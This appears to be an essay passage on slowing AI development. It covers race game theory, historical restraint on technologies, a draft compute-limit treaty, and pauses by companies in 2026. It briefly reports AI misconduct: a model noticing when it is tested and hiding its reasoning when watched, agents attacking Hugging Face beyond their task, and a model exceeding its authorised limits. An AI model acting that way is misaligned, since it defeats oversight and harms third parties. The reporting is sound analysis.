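*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research could convince people that a dangerous AI is safe, even if the AI systems doing the research aren't trying to deceive anyone. These systems would produce far more studies than people could check, and many of the studies might share a hidden mistake. Suppose ten studies each have a 10 percent chance of missing a danger. If their errors are independent, all ten will miss it one time in 10 billion. If they all rely on the same faulty test, all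 ten will miss it one time in ten, and adding more studies that rely on that test would not help.

Testing can reveal a problem without solving it, as happened at OpenAI in 2026. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that the company paused its largest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more safety tests on its new model, Astra. The testers found that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. OpenAI released Astra even though the testers had told the company that they couldn't determine whether it was safe.

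Better security helps if it stops thieves from copying a dangerous model. Learning that the tests are unreliable also helps, because researchers can try to design better ones. But the pause ended before they had done so, and a warning from the tests doesn't protect anyone if the company would release the model regardless of the results.

### Why extra time is easier to use in spaceflight

Engineers can usually test a spacecraft in small steps and see whether it works. If SpaceX's first attempt to refuel in orbit fails, its engineers can find the fault, change the design and try again. A rocket engine also can't recognise a test and behave better than it would on a real flight.

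Some questions about space settlement will take much longer to answer. Researchers may need decades to find out whether people can have healthy children in reduced gravity, and a sealed farm might work for five years and fail in the sixth. But they can begin with animals and small outposts, without putting anyone on Earth at risk. If the farm fails, the crew can leave as long as the outpost still has supplies and a way home.

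## Whether AI development can be slowed in practice

Even if extra time would make AI safer, a developer that slows down alone may fall behind. The table shows this problem for two developers, A and B, which could be companies or countries. Higher numbers are better, and only their order matters.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3 for each | 0 for A, 4 for B |
| **A races** | 4 for A, 0 for B | 2 for each |

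A and B face what economists call a prisoner's dilemma. Both would rather hold back together than race each other, but each does better by racing whatever the other does. If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2 instead of the 3 they would get by holding back together.

### Whether racing pays

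Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the view that a country, usually the United States, should race to AGI. Its supporters believe that developers could build AGI soon and that whoever controlled it alone could dominate everyone else. They conclude that national security depends on who gets it first, and they believe that a rival is already racing or soon will be. Many add that AI may start to speed up AI research, which could make even a small lead decisive.

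The paper accepts most of this for the sake of argument and still concludes that racing is a mistake. A race makes an AI more likely to escape control, which would hurt the winner too. If AGI really would let one country dominate the others, its rivals also have a reason to go to war before the AGI is finished. The authors doubt that winning would bring complete domination and point out that one country's decision to race encourages others to do the same.

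These dangers can change A's best choice. Suppose, as an invented example, that A gets 3 if both sides hold back, 2.5 if it races alone, because of the added risk, 1 if both race, and 0 if only B races. A should now hold back if B does. If p is the chance that B holds back, holding back is worth 3p to A and racing is worth 2.5p + (1 − p), so A should hold back if p is above two-thirds. Inspections that make each side trust the other might then be enough to prevent a race. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race.

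Companies may race to build AGI even when they expect to end up worse off. In Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), firms divide limited resources between speed, which improves their chance of being first, and safety. Splitting the same total among more firms shifts resources towards speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it does. Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. A firm might do this because it expects an even worse result if a rival gets there first. Based on the model, mergers, limits on resources or a cautious public developer could sometimes help, though mergers would also leave fewer people in control of the technology.

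### Technologies that people have held back

Katja Grace, who led the 2023 survey of AI researchers, thinks people worried about AI gave up on slowing it down before seriously considering the idea. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) describes colleagues who spent about fifteen years trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, yet called it hopelessly ambitious to ask others not to build a dangerous one. She also criticises treating any temporary delay as worthless.

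Her list of valuable technologies that people have slowed for safety or ethical reasons includes nuclear energy, genetically modified food, gene drives (which spread a chosen gene through a wild population), geoengineering and human cloning. She thinks economic pressure is weaker than people assume. For example, Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Coordination doesn't always need a world government, because people will avoid a technology without a treaty if they believe it would harm them.

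Her list shows that restraint is common, but few of the technologies on it offered investors as much as AI does. Two of her examples show more clearly what makes restraint last.

In July 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared the experiments could create bacteria that resisted antibiotics or caused cancer. Scientists appear to have complied. In February 1975 about 140 of them met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules, while keeping the most dangerous experiments off limits. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued binding rules for the laboratories it funded. It began to relax them substantially in 1979, as experience suggested that the danger was smaller than feared.

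The 1974 halt to some recombinant DNA experiments lasted about seven months, and strict controls lasted a few years. The halt held because few laboratories could do the work, most of them depended on public money, and the field's own leaders asked for restraint. The laboratories also faced little commercial competition, since Genentech, the first big company in the field, was founded only in 1976. AI companies, by contrast, already have customers, shareholders and rivals.

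Restraint on human cloning has lasted much longer. Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997. Many countries then banned the cloning of human babies, though the United States never passed a federal ban. Nearly thirty years later, nobody has credibly shown that a cloned baby has been born, even though Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018. But very few parents want a cloned child, and Dolly was the only success in 277 attempts, so a doctor who tried it on people would probably cause many miscarriages and face disgrace. Scientists later cloned human embryos for stem cells, which had an obvious medical use. The restraint on cloning babies is good evidence that a strong taboo can work without complete laws, but weaker evidence that a taboo could stop a technology that nearly every large company wants.

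### A draft treaty

A treaty could try to replace the missing trust with inspections. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted the full text of one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, and their draft spells out the ban those two want. The United States and China would lead the agreement, which would last until researchers could build superintelligence safely, possibly for decades.

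The draft forbids training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and requires approval and monitoring for training runs above 10²². DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴, so developers could keep using it but couldn't train another like it. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, a widely used AI chip, would have to keep their chips in a monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, the largest unmonitored cluster would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one.

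Inspectors would track new chips from the few factories that make them and look for existing ones through sales records, power use, intelligence services and whistleblowers. At first, inspectors would need continuing physical access to the chips. Countries that refused to join could face sanctions, and the draft would allow members to disrupt a project that threatened to build superintelligence.

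The draft treaty is weakest at controlling research. Better methods let developers train a stronger model with the same number of operations, so the limits would gradually become less effective. The draft therefore also bans some AI research, but a new idea is far easier to hide than a data centre, so inspectors would have to rely on interviews and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for such a treaty. They also think a pause by only one or two countries would gain little time. They estimate that Chinese companies would catch up about six months after a US pause, and that a pause by both countries would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up.

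The historian Niall Ferguson also wants arms control for AI. His *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026) compares the present to the years around 1960, before the superpowers began to limit their nuclear weapons. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks slowing AI could be even harder than negotiating those treaties. One reason is that satellites can count missile silos, but a data centre used to train a forbidden model may look just like one used to answer customers' questions.

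### How more chips weaken an agreement

An agreement to stop may become harder to keep over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both pause their work on stronger models and continue safety research. If the follower secretly resumes at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's level, because it can no longer copy new discoveries from the leader. That gives inspectors up to a year to detect the violation. But both countries keep acquiring chips, so after two years of honest compliance, a secret programme would need only 5.7 months to reach that level.

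In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 if both comply with the agreement, 1 if they race openly, and 3.2 if it cheats without being caught. A country caught cheating gets 1, because its rival restarts development. If q is the chance of being caught, cheating is worth q + 3.2 × (1 − q), which is no better than complying once q reaches about 32 percent. Inspectors can reach that detection rate at fairly low cost if they have a year. With less time they must work faster, which raises the cost until it exceeds the 1.5 that each country gains from the agreement over an open race.

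| Conditions | Last month when the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| Basic example | 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

These dates depend on values that Gan chose for illustration. Gan also assumes that being overtaken for a while is a serious loss in itself. In the basic example, the leader would still reach the most advanced AI first if it restarted on schedule after 36 months. The general warning is more reliable than the dates. The follower's catch-up time shrinks only because its computing power grows, so a treaty that also froze the number of chips would keep that time from shrinking. Gan doesn't test this remedy, which would also deprive ordinary customers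 of better service.

In the model, if the leading country alone adopts a monthly cap on risk, its own chance of causing a catastrophe falls from 75 to 65 percent. But the chance that either country causes one rises from 80 to 97 percent, because the cap slows the leader near the end and lets a less careful follower catch up when the AI models are most dangerous. A 12-month pause at the start, spent on safety research, lowers the chance that either country causes a catastrophe to 29 percent, assuming that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other. If it can't, the chance is 94 percent with the pause and 99 percent without it.

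### What companies and governments did in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its voluntary commitment to pause AI development. It had promised to pause whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, but it would now do so only if it also had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A company in a prisoner's dilemma would make the same choice, because it would do better by continuing whether or not its competitors paused.

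The US government wasn't pressing companies to slow down either. In May, President Trump postponed an executive order on reviewing new models because he thought it might endanger America's lead over China. Ferguson reports that the weaker version Trump signed on 2 June asked some companies to submit powerful models for a voluntary review 30 days before release.

In July a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test that didn't call for an attack. OpenAI then stopped some of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Neither company insisted that its rivals stop too, so a frightening incident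 can evidently produce a short pause without any agreement.

By September, company leaders were openly discussing a joint slowdown. Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was open to slowing down, possibly alongside other laboratories, according to The News International's *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (2026). On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for independent evaluators inside every leading company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, and finally an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian countries. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Altman also promised to admit evaluators and that Musk and Hassabis expressed support.

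Admitting evaluators is much easier than agreeing on a speed. The Indian Express reports that Amodei said some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts deals between rivals. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and noted that Meta had delayed a model on its own. Companies can act alone, as Meta did, but one company's delay doesn't delay its rivals' models.

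Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI. Alberto concluded from these reactions that the slowdown wouldn't happen. The suspicion in China had some basis, since Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips out of the country. Those restrictions might lengthen America's lead and so let it pause for longer, but they also give China less reason to trust an offer of joint restraint.

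The two governments did agree to talk. On 25 September the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on superintelligence, Reuters reported. Neither step limits training, but a treaty could still follow. Washington and Moscow set up their nuclear hotline in 1963, nine years before they first agreed to limit their long-range missiles, though AI may advance too quickly for a treaty to take that long.

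Four days later, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on superintelligence that calls for internal controls and outside auditors (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord shows that the largest companies will accept some outside scrutiny, but it doesn't require any of them to slow down.

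OpenAI had again paused training of its latest models after its agents misbehaved further. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests, according to Reuters. By mid-November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Zvi notes in *AI #195* that this model matched Anthropic's newest on one broad index of capability. Cancelling the October release therefore did little to weaken OpenAI's competitive position.

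In late November, Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), the company has moved dozens of engineers from making models more capable to making them safer, and more than 100 other employees are following. Smaller experiments continue, and Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop stronger ones. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Amodei calling the six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

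Outsiders cannot easily check Anthropic's delay because, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, only Anthropic knows the original date and decides when its safety work is finished. The post still concludes that Anthropic postponed something, because the company had mentioned the delay in October in its stock market listing documents, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Anthropic released new models in September and November, and Lifland estimates that the delay holds back dangerous capabilities by only a few days.

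On the same day as Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI had also suggested that companies publish how well their models predict text after the first stage of training, as a measure of the pace of progress. A common measure would make an agreement easier to check, but later training can make a model much more capable without changing its score on this measure.

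People who want a slowdown disagree with one another. Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that America is serious, and then negotiate. Zvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* objects that Anthropic is still racing towards superintelligence and encouraging others to race too, even if it sets a good example on safety.

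The events of 2026 show that companies can slow parts of their work for weeks, and even give up a release, without a treaty. Nobody has yet accepted a delay long enough to fall behind competitors. Gan's plan for reducing the risk to 8 percent includes a year of safety work, about nine times as long as Anthropic's six-week slowdown.

Voters may be more willing than their governments to slow AI development. Ferguson cites a poll in which 76 percent of Americans said AI needed regulation, and another in which two-thirds of people under 30 wanted slower development. In 2025, local opponents blocked or delayed at least 48 data centre projects worth $156 billion. Such opposition could slow AI without any international agreement, though companies might build elsewhere.

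### Why space is easier to regulate

Only about a dozen countries can launch satellites into orbit, and early-warning satellites can detect a large rocket within seconds. Launch companies need a government licence, so a government could delay a Mars mission by refusing one. A company can train a new AI model without anyone outside noticing. A stolen rocket design is also little use without factories and a launch site, but anyone with enough chips can run a stolen model.

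Countries also have a treaty to build on in space, but no comparable treaty for AI. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty rules out territorial claims and forbids countries to put nuclear weapons in orbit. It also makes each government responsible for supervising its own companies, and lets countries visit one another's Moon bases if they give notice and offer the same access in return.

The Outer Space Treaty bars countries from owning the Moon but doesn't specify whether a company can own the ice it digs up there. The United States passed a law in 2015 allowing its citizens to own what they extract, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have similar laws. The 1979 Moon Agreement called for international rules on such mining, but fewer than twenty countries joined, and none of the leading space powers did. Two companies that wanted the same ice-filled crater would therefore have no clear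 way to settle the dispute.

Timing may also explain much of the treaty's success. Governments gave up claims to places that nobody could yet occupy, so they sacrificed almost nothing. The taboo on cloned babies has been easy to keep for a similar reason. The treaty may become harder to enforce once countries have valuable bases to defend. Governments could have regulated AI just as easily before it became profitable. They have mostly lost that chance, but they still have it for self-copying space probes and cities on Mars.

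### What enforcement could cost

A slowdown gives power to whoever enforces it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but he doesn't want the industry to police itself. Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race when he called for a slowdown. Rules written by the leading companies might keep new competitors out and do little for safety.

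Governments could also abuse their powers under the draft treaty. They would have to know where every sizeable group of AI chips was, question researchers and punish some kinds of research, and they could use the same tools against critics or commercial rivals. The United States and China would be the first members of the council that ran the treaty, so two governments could set the rules for everyone else. Scher and colleagues prefer a small council because it can change the rules quickly. They admit that their plan could help authoritarian governments, but think the present race is more likely to do so, because whoever controlled a very powerful AI could use it for surveillance and repression. Their argument is plausible if such an AI is close, but if it is decades away, the world would be accepting the treaty's surveillance long before it faced the danger.

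A pause may also last longer than the reasons for it. Grace mentions that American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a common bacterium, from the 1970s to the 2000s, while infections killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Nobody knows how many of those deaths a vaccine would have prevented, but the ban might have made sense for a few years and lasted about three decades. By contrast, the biologists who stopped their experiments in 1974 had planned from the start to meet and decide how to resume.

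The draft treaty sets no such date. Its council would have to judge when researchers could build superintelligence safely, and its members might never be sure enough.
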